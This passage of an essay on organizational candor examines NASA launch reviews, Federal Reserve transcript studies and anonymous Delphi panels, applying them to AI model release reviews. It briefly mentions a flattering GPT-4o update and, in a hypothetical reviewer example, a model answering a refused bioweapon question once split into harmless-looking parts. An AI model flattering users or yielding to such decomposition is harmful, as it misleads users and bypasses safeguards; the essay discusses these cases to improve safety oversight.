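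The officials reviewing Discovery's launch were also each asked for a position. When Ham asked during Columbia's flight whether there were any questions, everyone who said nothing appeared to agree. In a readiness poll, each official has to say "go" or "no-go", so someone with a serious doubt can't stay silent unnoticed and must either voice the doubt or publicly endorse the launch. Objecting is also less awkward, because the chair has asked for an answer and the objector isn't interrupting.

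The two officials could write that answer on the certificate, so nobody could shorten their objections to "a repair job after landing" before they reached Griffin, or leave them out of the minutes. The certificate also put some pressure on Griffin to explain himself, since anyone who looked at the record would see that he had launched against the advice of his safety chief and chief engineer. Google's reviewers had no such protection in 2023, when their recommendation not to launch Bard was edited out of the risk evaluation.

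But NASA already had readiness polls and a signed certificate before Columbia. The foam strike that Ham later called poorly explained had gone through that process without anyone seriously challenging the decision to fly. A company that copies the poll and the certificate, but leaves its reviewers dependent on the people who want to launch, may collect signatures without hearing the reviewers' doubts.

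The case is also limited evidence because the two dissenters, O'Connor and Scolese, were among the most senior officials at NASA and dealt with Griffin regularly. A junior tester at an AI company is in a position more like that of Rocha, who was at least two levels below Ham. After the accident, NASA gave people like Rocha other ways to raise concerns. He lists anonymous forms at Mission Management Team meetings, direct e-mails to upper management, an ombuds office, and a process for appealing as far as the administrator.

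### What two flights can and can't prove

The Columbia team was assessing sudden damage during a flight, while the Discovery review took place before launch and concerned a problem that engineers had studied for months. Everyone in 2006 also remembered the recent deaths of Columbia's seven astronauts. Any of these differences could have made people more willing to object in 2006, so a comparison of just two flights can't show how much independence, polls and written objections contributed.

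Columbia's last flight is famous because it ended in disaster. Engineers may have kept similar doubts to themselves on many flights that landed safely, and investigators had little reason to interview those engineers. A fair comparison would need reviews chosen without regard to how the flights ended, and a record of what the participants privately believed.

Discovery's safe return is very weak evidence that O'Connor and Scolese were wrong. In an invented example, the dissenters put the chance of losing the vehicle at 1 in 50, while the administrator puts it at 1 in 200. Both expect the flight to succeed. If an observer starts with even odds on who is right, the probability that the dissenters are right after a safe landing is

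0.98 / (0.98 + 0.995) ≈ 49.6%.

After Discovery's safe landing, the probability that the dissenters were right is still close to 50%. It would take about 150 safe flights in a row to make the odds ten to one against them, and the shuttle flew only 135 missions in total.

The disagreement was also partly about which risks were worth taking, and the flight's outcome could not settle that part. If foam had damaged Discovery and the crew had waited safely on the station for a rescue, the dissenters would have been right about the danger to the vehicle, and Griffin would have been right about the crew's chances of survival.

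### Polling the reviewers of an AI model

An AI company that already collects its testers' written estimates could add a readiness poll with fairly little extra work. Each reviewer would sign a form marked "release" or "don't release" and name the evidence they most want. On such a form, the engineers who agreed on January 27 that Columbia was safe could have added that they still wanted photographs. The decision-maker would reply in writing to each objection before approving the release.

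Signing can discourage candor, so the company could offer an anonymous form alongside the signed one and have the reviewers report to someone outside the product team.

Such habits can fade even after a disaster. In 2008, Levin quoted Rocha saying that NASA was "a different world today" and that people were less afraid to e-mail their superiors. Three years later, Rocha warned that managers weren't inviting dissent as strongly as they had just after the accident, so that "one has to be quite assertive", and that the demand to prove a shuttle unsafe was subtly returning. An AI company could watch for this by tracking how often anyone votes against a release. If several releases in a row pass without a vote against, a practice review with a planted flaw would show whether anyone is still willing to object.

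## Federal Reserve meetings before and after members knew their words would be published

Meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, come closer than the Discovery case to isolating the effect of attribution on candor. Discovery's dissenters signed their objections, but NASA had changed too much since Columbia for their case to show how signing affects candor. In 1993 the Federal Reserve officials who set interest rates learned that the public would eventually read what each of them had said. Alan Greenspan chaired the meetings before and after, so the most powerful person in the room stayed the same.

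### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year to set interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. All of them join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one meeting.

Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, which summarized the discussion without naming speakers. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first typed up nearly complete transcripts and kept copies. Most members found out about the transcripts on a conference call in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* reports that the 17 years of stored transcripts also surprised many other top Fed officials. The Fed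 soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

Greenspan had argued against publication. He told Congress that the committee couldn't work well if members feared exposure of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

Researchers therefore have word-for-word records of members who thought their remarks were private, and of many of the same members after they knew their words would be published. The 1993 change came from outside pressure and surprised most of the committee, so it resembles an experiment more than most reforms do. However, it only added a future public audience, since Greenspan had always heard who disagreed with him.

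### Fewer open disagreements with the chairman

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used the transcripts to test whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. The data cover 1989 to 1997. In those years Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and then the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage coded whether each member spoke against the proposal.

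Members were less likely to do so after 1993, even after Meade and Stasavage accounted for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. In an earlier version of the paper, *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), they found the same for opinions on the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

Votes are a useful check because the Fed published them both before and after 1993. If publishing the transcripts caused the drop in spoken disagreement, votes should have changed less. Meade and Stasavage report that publication had no effect on votes in their statistical model. The raw counts fit this explanation less well. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives them for voting members, excluding 1993.

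| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke against the chairman's proposal | 48 of 325 (14.8%) | 27 of 320 (8.4%) | −6.3 points |
| Voted against | 35 of 325 (10.8%) | 13 of 320 (4.1%) | −6.7 points |

Spoken disagreement fell by 44%, but votes against the chairman fell by 63%. A difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts one change in percentage points from the other, gives no evidence that publication reduced spoken disagreement. Something else, such as new members or easier decisions, may have made the whole committee more inclined to agree.

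Votes are an imperfect comparison, though. A member who has endorsed the proposal aloud can hardly vote against it, so if publication discouraged members from voicing disagreement, it may also have reduced votes against the chairman. Subtracting the fall in votes would then remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The counts are also so small that, even if every opinion were independent, the true fall in spoken disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 percentage points. The uncertainty is greater than that because the same people spoke at many meetings.

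Gardner and Woolley (2017) raise similar doubts in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*. Few members had disagreed with Greenspan even before 1993, new appointments brought in moderates, and Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement. His standing also complicates any comparison of the two periods. If members trusted his judgment more by 1997 than in 1989, disagreement fell partly because they sincerely agreed with him.

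### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to avoid these problems by comparing members with each other. They expected publication to have two opposite effects. The discipline effect is that people prepare better when outsiders can judge their work. The conformity effect is that people avoid standing out, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else. VoxEU's plain-language summary, *Central bank transparency and committee deliberation*, describes conformist members as "parroting the views of their colleagues".

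Both effects should be stronger for newcomers, whose ability outsiders don't yet know. The researchers tested whether members with less experience in the Federal Reserve system changed more after 1993 than veterans did. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all members equally at a given meeting, such as a recession. They studied the 19 members serving when the news broke, using meetings from the four years before and the four years after.

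They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members presented assessments they had prepared over several weeks, and Greenspan said little. In the policy discussion, he spoke first, so the others had to react to his position. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers, and measured what each member talked about with an algorithm that groups words into topics. They estimated disagreement from topics that had accompanied spoken disagreement in earlier, hand-coded data.

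The table's last column gives the additional change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. Both columns are percentages of the average before members knew their words would be published.

| Measure | Average change | Additional change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
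| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing, policy discussion | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data to both the economic and policy discussions and covered a wider range of topics in the economic one, which suggests that they prepared more. In the policy discussion, they spoke up less often, asked fewer questions and covered a narrower range of topics. They also became about 3 percentage points less likely than veterans to disagree with Greenspan (p = 0.025).

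The evidence on disagreement is the weakest. On average, members' estimated chance of disagreeing didn't fall significantly. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded measure instead of their own, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The effect also lost significance when they sorted the words into 70 topics rather than 40. The falls in questions and statements are clearer, but a member can ask fewer questions without hiding an opinion.

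The evidence on preparation also has a weakness. As a check, the researchers pretended that the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion then appeared to rise by 47.5% relative to veterans, almost exactly as much as after the real change. That estimate could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and in the policy discussion newcomers' use of numbers appeared to fall relative to veterans after the pretend change. So the newcomers' greater use of numbers in the policy discussion after the real change is better evidence of preparation.

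Some of the average changes may be unrelated to members' reputations. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections and lowered the count of statements. The Clinton administration appointed more academic economists as governors, and an influential 1993 paper by the economist John Taylor may have made discussions of interest rates more technical everywhere. Comparing newcomers with veterans accounts for these changes if they affected both groups equally, but it wouldn't account for Greenspan's growing reputation if newcomers were more impressed by it.

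### Which effect was stronger

Members' remarks become more informative when they prepare and less informative when they conform. To compare these effects, Hansen and colleagues gave each member an influence score, calculated much as a search engine ranks web pages. Members score highly if their colleagues, especially influential ones, later discuss the topics they raised.

After 1993, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4% relative to that of veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between topics. They concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, but cautioned that this doesn't prove interest-rate decisions improved.

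Conformity could explain part of this result. If newcomers stick to the topics everyone else is discussing and the committee returns to them six weeks later, the newcomers will seem to have predicted the conversation. A second version of the score is less open to this objection because it links members' prepared remarks on the economy to the policy discussion later in the same meeting. By that measure, newcomers' influence on the committee rose by 1.8% to 6.7%, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan was weak. The study provides good evidence that attribution improved preparation, and more tentative evidence that the improvement outweighed the loss of frankness.

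### Debate outside the meeting

Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead members to agree on positions in private conversations before the meetings, then announce them there. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) developed this into a theory in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*. In this theory, experts who care about their reputations want to hide disagreement, because competent people are expected to reach the same answer. If the public can read the official debate, the experts will hold their actual debate elsewhere.

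Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described something like this in his memoir. Greenspan visited governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning, and later did so at the Board's Monday meeting. Meyer called those Monday discussions "a much truer give-and-take" than the official meeting the next day, where members read prepared remarks. He had heard that the official presentations used to be more spontaneous.

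Spoken disagreements fell from 17 to 5 among governors, but only from 31 to 22 among the regional presidents, who didn't attend the Board's discussions. These counts fit the theory, but Meyer arrived three years after the change, so his memoir can't show that such conversations were rare before it. Hansen and colleagues also found that their main results got stronger when they excluded every governor except Greenspan, so private talks among governors can't explain those results.

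If debate did move out of the meetings, the transcripts exaggerate the loss of candor. Governors may have told Greenspan exactly what they thought before a meeting and then agreed with him on the record. This would still have hurt the Reserve Bank presidents, who didn't hear those doubts and couldn't answer them.

### Later studies

Gardner and Woolley examined every transcript from 1978 to 2007 and counted sentences with words typical of reasoned argument. These made up 14.3% of sentences before members knew their words would be published and 18.6% after, but the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After accounting for who was chairman, economic conditions and other factors, they found no significant effect of publication. Members did use fewer contractions right after the change, which suggests they were speaking more formally, but this mostly wore off.

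This is reassuring about the quality of argument but not necessarily about candor, since a member can give good reasons for a position they don't privately hold. The study doesn't directly contradict the finding that members disagreed less with the chairman.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), the largest study, supports that finding. It covers 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and counts a member as disagreeing if the member's preferred rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chairman's. After members knew their words would be published, disagreement among governors fell from 29% by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. Among presidents, it fell by about 4 points.

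The study also found that publication probably improved members' recommendations overall, making them better in recessions and worse in booms. In its model, members who want to look competent and unbiased suppress their own leanings toward high or low rates. Members became less candid about their private preferences, but some of what they held back was bias. The conclusion about recommendations depends on the model's estimate of the right policy at each meeting, which nobody can observe directly.

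The disagreement that remained was still useful. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, looked for disagreement that appeared in the minutes but not in the vote. Adding it to a forecasting model based on 123 public data series cut errors in predicting the range of future economic growth by about 4%, whereas adding the committee's stated view of the risks did not help. They report that the 1993 change halved recorded disagreement without detectably altering what it revealed about growth, though they could have missed a small effect. Because the minutes attribute views only to groups of members, the result suggests that a record can preserve useful doubts without naming who held them.

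### A public audience later and a boss today

A member who contradicted Greenspan in 1995 knew that Greenspan would hear it immediately and the public would read it about five years later. For an AI tester who contradicts a vice-president, the vice-president is the audience that matters. Greenspan always knew who was speaking, so the Fed evidence can't show what would happen if the most powerful listener didn't know.

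Members of the committee also had more protection than most employees. A governor's full term is 14 years, and each regional bank's board appoints its president, subject to the governors' approval. A tester whose manager decides on promotions has more to lose, and sooner, so letting a boss see who said what may well produce more conformity than the Fed studies found. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, described this kind of pressure when he said that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately. A book quoted him in 1987, when members still thought their words were private.

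The closest parallel to the Federal Reserve members in an AI company is a tester who suspects that a court, regulator or journalist may read the company's messages years later. Hiding the tester's name from executives does not address that worry. Companies also write more carefully for the public than for themselves, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report, but that wording was the company's rather than a named individual's.

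### Names in an AI review

Removing names from testers' reports could make them franker, but the Fed evidence suggests that the testers might also prepare less. An invented example shows how the two can offset each other. Suppose that a model has 100 flaws. Testers who sign their reports work harder and find 70 of them, but mention only 80% of those they find. Testers who don't sign find 60 and mention 95%. The company then learns of

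signed: 70 × 0.80 = 56 flaws  
unsigned: 60 × 0.95 = 57 flaws.

The choice hardly matters here. If testers fear their executives so much that they would report only half of their findings under their own names, signing reduces the total to 35, and the company should remove the names. If they already speak freely, removing the names would harm their preparation more than it improved their candor.

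The total also doesn't show which flaws go unreported. After 1993, committee members cited more numbers and asked fewer questions. Testers who followed the same pattern would still report measured failures but leave out half-formed suspicions, such as the impression that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off. Those suspicions are hard to defend years later, and automated tests won't supply them.

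Anonymous reports also make it harder to hold people accountable. If a company doesn't know who gave which estimate, it can't learn whose estimates tend to be right or ask a careless tester to do better. Confidential reports would largely avoid this problem. Organizers of Delphi panels, which gather expert estimates without names, face the same trade-off.

According to Hansen and colleagues, the Bank of England's rate-setters debate freely on the first day of their meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with speakers named, after eight years, but not of the first. An AI company could similarly let testers discuss a model without recording who said what, and then ask each of them for a signed assessment with evidence. It should invite every tester to the unrecorded discussion, including the most junior. Otherwise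 some would miss the frankest conversation, as the Fed's regional presidents did when the governors held theirs before the official meeting.

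## Delphi panels and expert estimates given without names

Experts on a Delphi panel answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Nobody has to contradict a senior person face to face. At the Federal Reserve, Greenspan always knew who was disagreeing with him, which a Delphi panel would have hidden. Experiments suggest that people criticize more when their comments are anonymous, but offer little support for the common belief that anonymity leads groups to better decisions.

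### How Delphi and IDEA work

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for the US Air Force, which wanted better forecasts of how technology would affect warfare. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* dates the project to 1948. The first journal article, Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), gives the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know where its experts disagree and why.

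According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, the Delphi method has four parts: anonymity, rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Anonymity keeps panelists from deferring to someone who seems more senior or more expert. The rounds let them reconsider their answers. The organizer controls the feedback so that everyone hears the views of the whole group, not just those of its most vocal members. At the end, the organizer summarizes the answers with a statistic such as the median.

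"Anonymity" can mean several things here. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide for medical researchers, describes panels whose administrator knows who everyone is but hides it from the other panelists, which makes the panels confidential rather than anonymous. The guide also describes online meetings where everyone can see who is attending, but the software hides who cast each vote, even from the organizers.

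Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), describes a series of four questionnaires in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*. After a round, the organizer works out the range that contains the middle half of the answers and invites anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. An unusual estimate therefore prompts a request for reasons, whereas a group in a meeting might pass over it.

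IDEA is a newer version of Delphi that lets the experts talk to each other. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the order:

1. Each expert studies the problem alone and gives a private first estimate.
2. A facilitator combines the estimates, shows the experts the results and leads a discussion.
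3. Each expert gives a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates into a final result.

Experts using IDEA also give four numbers instead of one: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. A tester might answer 10%, 60%, 40% and "80% sure". The purpose is to reduce overconfidence, but the range also helps with candor, since someone reluctant to give 40% as a best guess can still say 40% is possible.

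The discussion brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi removes, but everyone records an estimate before it starts and gives the final one in private.

### What a private first estimate preserves

Suppose five reviewers each have a private estimate of the chance that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody collects these estimates, and a vice-president opens the meeting by saying the risk is about 5%. If all five reviewers move halfway toward that figure, their estimates change as follows.

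| | Private opinion | After the vice-president says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2% | 3.5% |
| Reviewer B | 5% | 5% |
| Reviewer C | 8% | 6.5% |
| Reviewer D | 20% | 12.5% |
| Reviewer E | 40% | 22.5% |
| Median | 8% | 6.5% |
| Mean | 15% | 10% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 38 points | 19 points |

Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this drift toward a number a person has just heard. The halfway shift is hypothetical, and real reviewers might move much less or adopt the vice-president's figure outright.

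The median falls by only 1.5 points, so a company that looked only at medians would hardly notice the change. But the mean falls by a third and the spread halves, which makes the group look less worried and more certain. If the company required extra safeguards whenever the mean was above 12%, the vice-president's opening remark would have changed the decision.

With a private first round, the company would have the 40% on record before the vice-president spoke. It could then ask Reviewer E what had changed.

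Reviewer E's estimate won't persuade anyone until E explains it. A's and E's estimates fall outside the middle half of the five, which runs from 5% to 20%, so under Helmer's rule the facilitator would ask both for their reasons. E might write that the model refused the standard test question but answered all of it when a tester split it into a dozen harmless-looking parts. The facilitator could send this explanation to the whole panel without E's name or estimate, and the other four could try the same approach themselves.

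If the trick works, the panel might revise its estimates to 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with a median of 20%. If a colleague replies that the released product will have a filter that blocks such sequences, E might drop to 10% and the median would stay at 8%. In both cases, the panel considers E's reason without needing to know E's rank.

### Whether anonymity improves decisions

Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They compared Delphi groups with statistical groups, in which a researcher combines people's separate estimates. Delphi groups did better in twelve studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

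These results provide little evidence about the effect of anonymity itself. Members of a statistical group don't face each other either, so Delphi's advantage over statistical groups must come from something else, probably the chance to revise an answer after seeing what others think. In ordinary discussion, people can see who is talking, but they also take turns and interrupt each other, so comparing it with Delphi doesn't isolate the effect of anonymity. Counting studies also gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one.

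The most direct test would be to run the same Delphi panel with and without names. Experiments on electronic meetings come close. Participants type comments into shared software, and researchers vary only whether each comment carries its author's name. *Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) combined twelve such studies, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. The table gives the correlation between anonymity and each outcome. By the usual convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one.

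| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with anonymity | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Total number of statements | 9 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Original solutions | 10 | 0.12 | No |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 | No |
| Decision quality | 8 | −0.02 | No |
| How effective members thought the system was | 3 | −0.28 | Yes |

Anonymous groups were much more critical, but their decisions were no better. The true correlation between anonymity and decision quality plausibly lies between −0.14 and 0.12, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for groups like these.

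The effect on criticism varied a lot between studies. It was strong where members of the named groups could see each other or had met beforehand (an average of 0.68), and weak and unreliable otherwise (0.19). Perhaps people find it awkward to criticize someone under their own name only when that person is nearby. Reviewers at an AI company usually know each other, so removing names might well make them more critical.

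Anonymity may draw out more criticism without improving decisions, because people find unsigned objections easier to ignore. In *The Eyes Have It*, McLeod, Baron and colleagues (1997) gave groups an investment decision that required members to pool information only some of them held. People with a minority opinion argued for it most often when they were anonymous, but their arguments had the most influence, both on colleagues' private opinions and on the group's decision, when the group met face to face. If the same is true in launch reviews, a company that removed names could collect many more doubts but act on fewer of them.

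*Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000) argues that anonymity takes away some of the tools people use to persuade each other. In its experiment, the anonymous groups compensated by writing more persuasive messages and doing more to manage the discussion, and they reached consensus about as often as the named groups.

Some experiments found that anonymity had benefits other than better decisions. *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, by Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, found that anonymous members were more probing and built more on each other's ideas. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, researchers planted someone in each group to write either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a planted critic produced the most original solutions, though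 the average solution was no better. That may still be useful in a risk review, where the aim is to find as many ways for a model to fail as possible and one good idea can make up for many poor ones.

A company could try to get both franker comments and the persuasive force of a live argument by having the chair of the meeting argue for an unsigned objection. The chair would answer questions about it and refuse to move on until someone had rebutted it. Reviewer E could then watch colleagues debate the split-up question without having to defend it in front of the vice-president. The chair would need to understand the objection well, and might have to consult its author privately first.

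### Experiments without a boss

Most of the studies behind Postmes and Lea's null result on decision quality put people together for a single session of no more than 30 or 40 minutes. Nobody in such a group controls anyone else's promotion, so members have less reason to hold back when their names are attached. The result is good evidence against the idea that anonymity improves group decisions in general, but weaker evidence about staff who are reporting to an executive.

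An experiment with real managers found an effect that studies of laboratory groups may have missed. Murray Turoff and his colleagues asked groups of five middle managers at a large company to discuss decisions by computer, under either their real names or pen names. Turoff recalls in an undated mailing-list message, *credentials, pen names, and etc*, that only the pen-name groups were willing to discuss whether past company policies had been mistakes. The debriefing showed that the managers' biggest fear was that they might one day work for someone whose decision they had criticized.

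This account is one researcher's memory of an experiment he favored, and he wrote it while away from his files. But the managers' worry could easily arise in a launch review. A tester who calls last year's safeguards inadequate may be criticizing the person who will lead the team next year. Asking today's executives to leave the room would not address that worry, because any of the remaining colleagues could become the tester's boss.

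Partial anonymity may not be enough if people still know each other's rank. In *Overcoming social awareness in computer-supported groups*, Weisband expected low-status members of three-person groups to participate more equally and have more influence when the group met by computer, but they didn't. Weisband concluded that people who knew about status differences used them to form impressions of each other, so meeting by computer didn't make those differences matter less. An AI company that replaced the names on comments with labels like "senior researcher" or "contractor" might leave most of the problem unsolved.

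Anonymity also may not work by reducing fear. Kahai, Avolio and Sosik, in *Effects of source and participant anonymity and difference in initial opinions*, found that feeling inhibited did not explain anonymity's effect on how much people took part. The effect depended on the type of anonymity and on whether the group's members initially agreed. An anonymous channel may therefore have more effect in a divided panel than in one that mostly agrees, or the reverse, and a company would have to test which is true for its own staff.

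### False agreement in anonymous panels

People can conform to a group even when its members are anonymous. In *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2001), Postmes, Spears and colleagues subtly prompted groups to value either efficiency or helping others, then gave them a problem to solve. The groups' solutions followed the prompted value when members were anonymous, but not when they were identifiable. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who can't see each other as individuals may think of themselves more as group members and follow the group's norms more closely.

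The same could happen on a panel of AI company staff who share a strong belief that their company is the careful one, or that it has to ship before a rival does. Anonymity would protect a tester who wanted to challenge that belief, but might also make the others hold to it more firmly. Turoff's experiment may have shown both effects. Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson cautiously interpreted the results in the published version, *Experiments in group decision making, 3* (1989), as support for more "deindividuation" under pen names, meaning a greater tendency to go along with the group.

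Delphi's feedback can produce agreement too. In most of RAND's experiments, as Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports, the panelists' answers converged markedly from one round to the next. This may be because they learned from each other, but it may also be because they anchored on the group's median just as they would on a vice-president's opinion. Suppose that the five reviewers see only their median of 8% and all move halfway toward it. Their estimates become

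5%, 6.5%, 8%, 14% and 24%.

The median is still 8%, but the mean has fallen from 15% to 11.5% and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has halved, even though no executive has spoken and nobody has learned anything about the model. If reasons are circulated along with the numbers, people at least have something better than the median to respond to.

Helmer's rule can add to the pressure. Reviewer E has to write an explanation to stay at 40%, but could avoid this by dropping to 20%, the edge of the middle range. A busy reviewer with a vague suspicion might well do that. Asking everyone for a reason, including those near the median, would remove this incentive and might also reveal that the three reviewers in the middle were guessing.

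*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of medical panels, reports the criticism that Delphi may lead people to conform rather than reach a true consensus. It also warns that a panel can seem to agree more than it does because some members dropped out. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* notes that those who leave may be the busiest, the least interested or the most dissenting. If Reviewer E leaves after the first round, the remaining estimates are 2%, 5%, 8% and 20%. Their median is 6.5%, the same as after the vice-president's remark, and their mean is 8.75%, even lower than the mean after that remark. A company should therefore report how many people left and what they said before leaving.

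*The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* also points out that panelists may still defer to authority if they can see each other's institutions, and may endorse whatever seems professionally appropriate even when they privately disagree. The second problem is harder to fix. At an AI company, the respectable answer might be that the risk is low but deserves monitoring, and someone could give that answer out of habit even on an unsigned form.

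### How well people guess who wrote a comment

Removing names doesn't hide the author if colleagues can recognize the writing. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, tested this with 124 business students in 32 groups of three to five, who had been in their groups for about four months on average. Each group spent 45 minutes typing unsigned comments about privacy and ethics at work. The students then guessed which group member had written each of a random selection of the comments, and the researchers checked the guesses against a record of which computer each comment came from.

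The students were right in 60% of their guesses, compared with 35% by chance. They could leave a comment blank when they weren't sure, and counting blanks as misses lowers the figure to 43%. Jokes were the easiest comments to attribute. Students who had communicated more with the rest of their group guessed somewhat better, but longer or more vivid comments were no easier to identify.

Anonymous contributors are harder to identify in larger groups. *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems* (Hayne and Rice, 1997) studied seven groups of people who had worked together and found that only about 12% of guesses about who wrote a comment were right. The groups had 13 to 26 members, so chance alone would have produced about 6%. The members had known each other for five years on average, far longer than the students, yet a tester in such a group could be fairly confident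 that a colleague's guess would be wrong.

Wrong guesses can do harm too. Four in ten of the students' guesses named the wrong person. In a company, an executive could hold a blunt remark against someone who hadn't made it, and that person couldn't deny it because the executive would never mention the suspicion.

A panel of AI testers would probably be easier to see through than the students were. The students all discussed the same general questions, whereas testers have specialties. Even so, one student's comment mentioned having worked in human resources at a defense contractor, which would identify the writer to anyone who knew the group's résumés. In an invented example, a vice-president reads an unsigned remark about viruses from a panel of five and knows that one member is a virologist. If the virologist is ten times as likely as each of the others to have written it, the probability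 that the virologist did so is

10 / (10 + 4) ≈ 71%.

On a panel of twenty with one virologist, the probability that the virologist wrote the remark would be 10 / (10 + 19), or about 34%. If the facilitator rewrites the remark in plain language, so that the virologist is only three times as likely as any other panelist to have written it, the probability on the five-person panel falls from about 71% to 3 / (3 + 4), or about 43%. Rewriting could also remove the detail that made the remark convincing, as happened to the engineers' doubts about Columbia, so the author should approve the new wording before anyone else sees it.

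Candor also depends on how recognizable people think they are. Hayne and colleagues cite several studies in which members of such groups believed that they couldn't identify other people's comments but that others might be able to identify theirs. A tester who believes this may hold back even if nobody could guess who wrote the comments. They also cite research by Craig Scott in which people became more confident over time about who had written what, although they were generally wrong. Drawing on Scott's work, Hayne and colleagues suggest that influential members may feel threatened by anonymous messages and try harder to work out who sent them. If so, the executives testers most want to hide from could be the ones who try hardest to identify them.

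A company can reduce these risks by using a facilitator from outside the product team and withholding individual comments from executives until the panel finishes. It could also ask every panelist to comment on every topic, so that a remark about viruses doesn't automatically point to the virologist. If only one person has the relevant knowledge, it would be more honest to tell that person that anonymity is impossible and offer a private conversation with the decision-maker instead.

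### Recent panels on AI risk

Researchers have begun to use both Delphi and IDEA to assess AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from around the world on 24 risks. The researchers first tested the questionnaire on six people from research, policy and industry, who talked through their reasoning as they answered. After this test, the researchers revised the severity thresholds. The questions covered how severe each risk was, which sectors were vulnerable and who was responsible for acting. The researchers separately asked the experts which three risks worried them most for the period 2025 to 2030.

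The experts gave written reasons with their ratings in the second and third rounds. The researchers published three to five excerpts for each risk, identified only by the type of comment and the sector or organization it concerned. With 272 people on the panel, readers would struggle to guess who wrote an excerpt. But the researchers chose excerpts partly for reflecting a pattern across several experts. That suits a survey of opinion, but a launch review that chose which reasons to circulate the same way would leave out a discovery made by only one tester.

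IDEA has been more common in attempts to quantify AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts use it to estimate every quantity in a risk model. The organizers focus the discussion on disagreements and use the median at that stage to limit the influence of outliers. Because a median can hide the most worried reviewer's estimate, a company that used this method for a launch decision should show its decision-makers every estimate.

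*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much AI could help criminals attack computer systems. Experts see how an AI model scored on a benchmark and estimate how a model that capable would change each factor in an attack, such as its chance of success. They give all four of IDEA's numbers and their reasons, in two rounds. A single model of a ransomware attack has ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert must make 50 estimates. The process takes weeks or months and costs money, which may explain why some researchers want to automate it.

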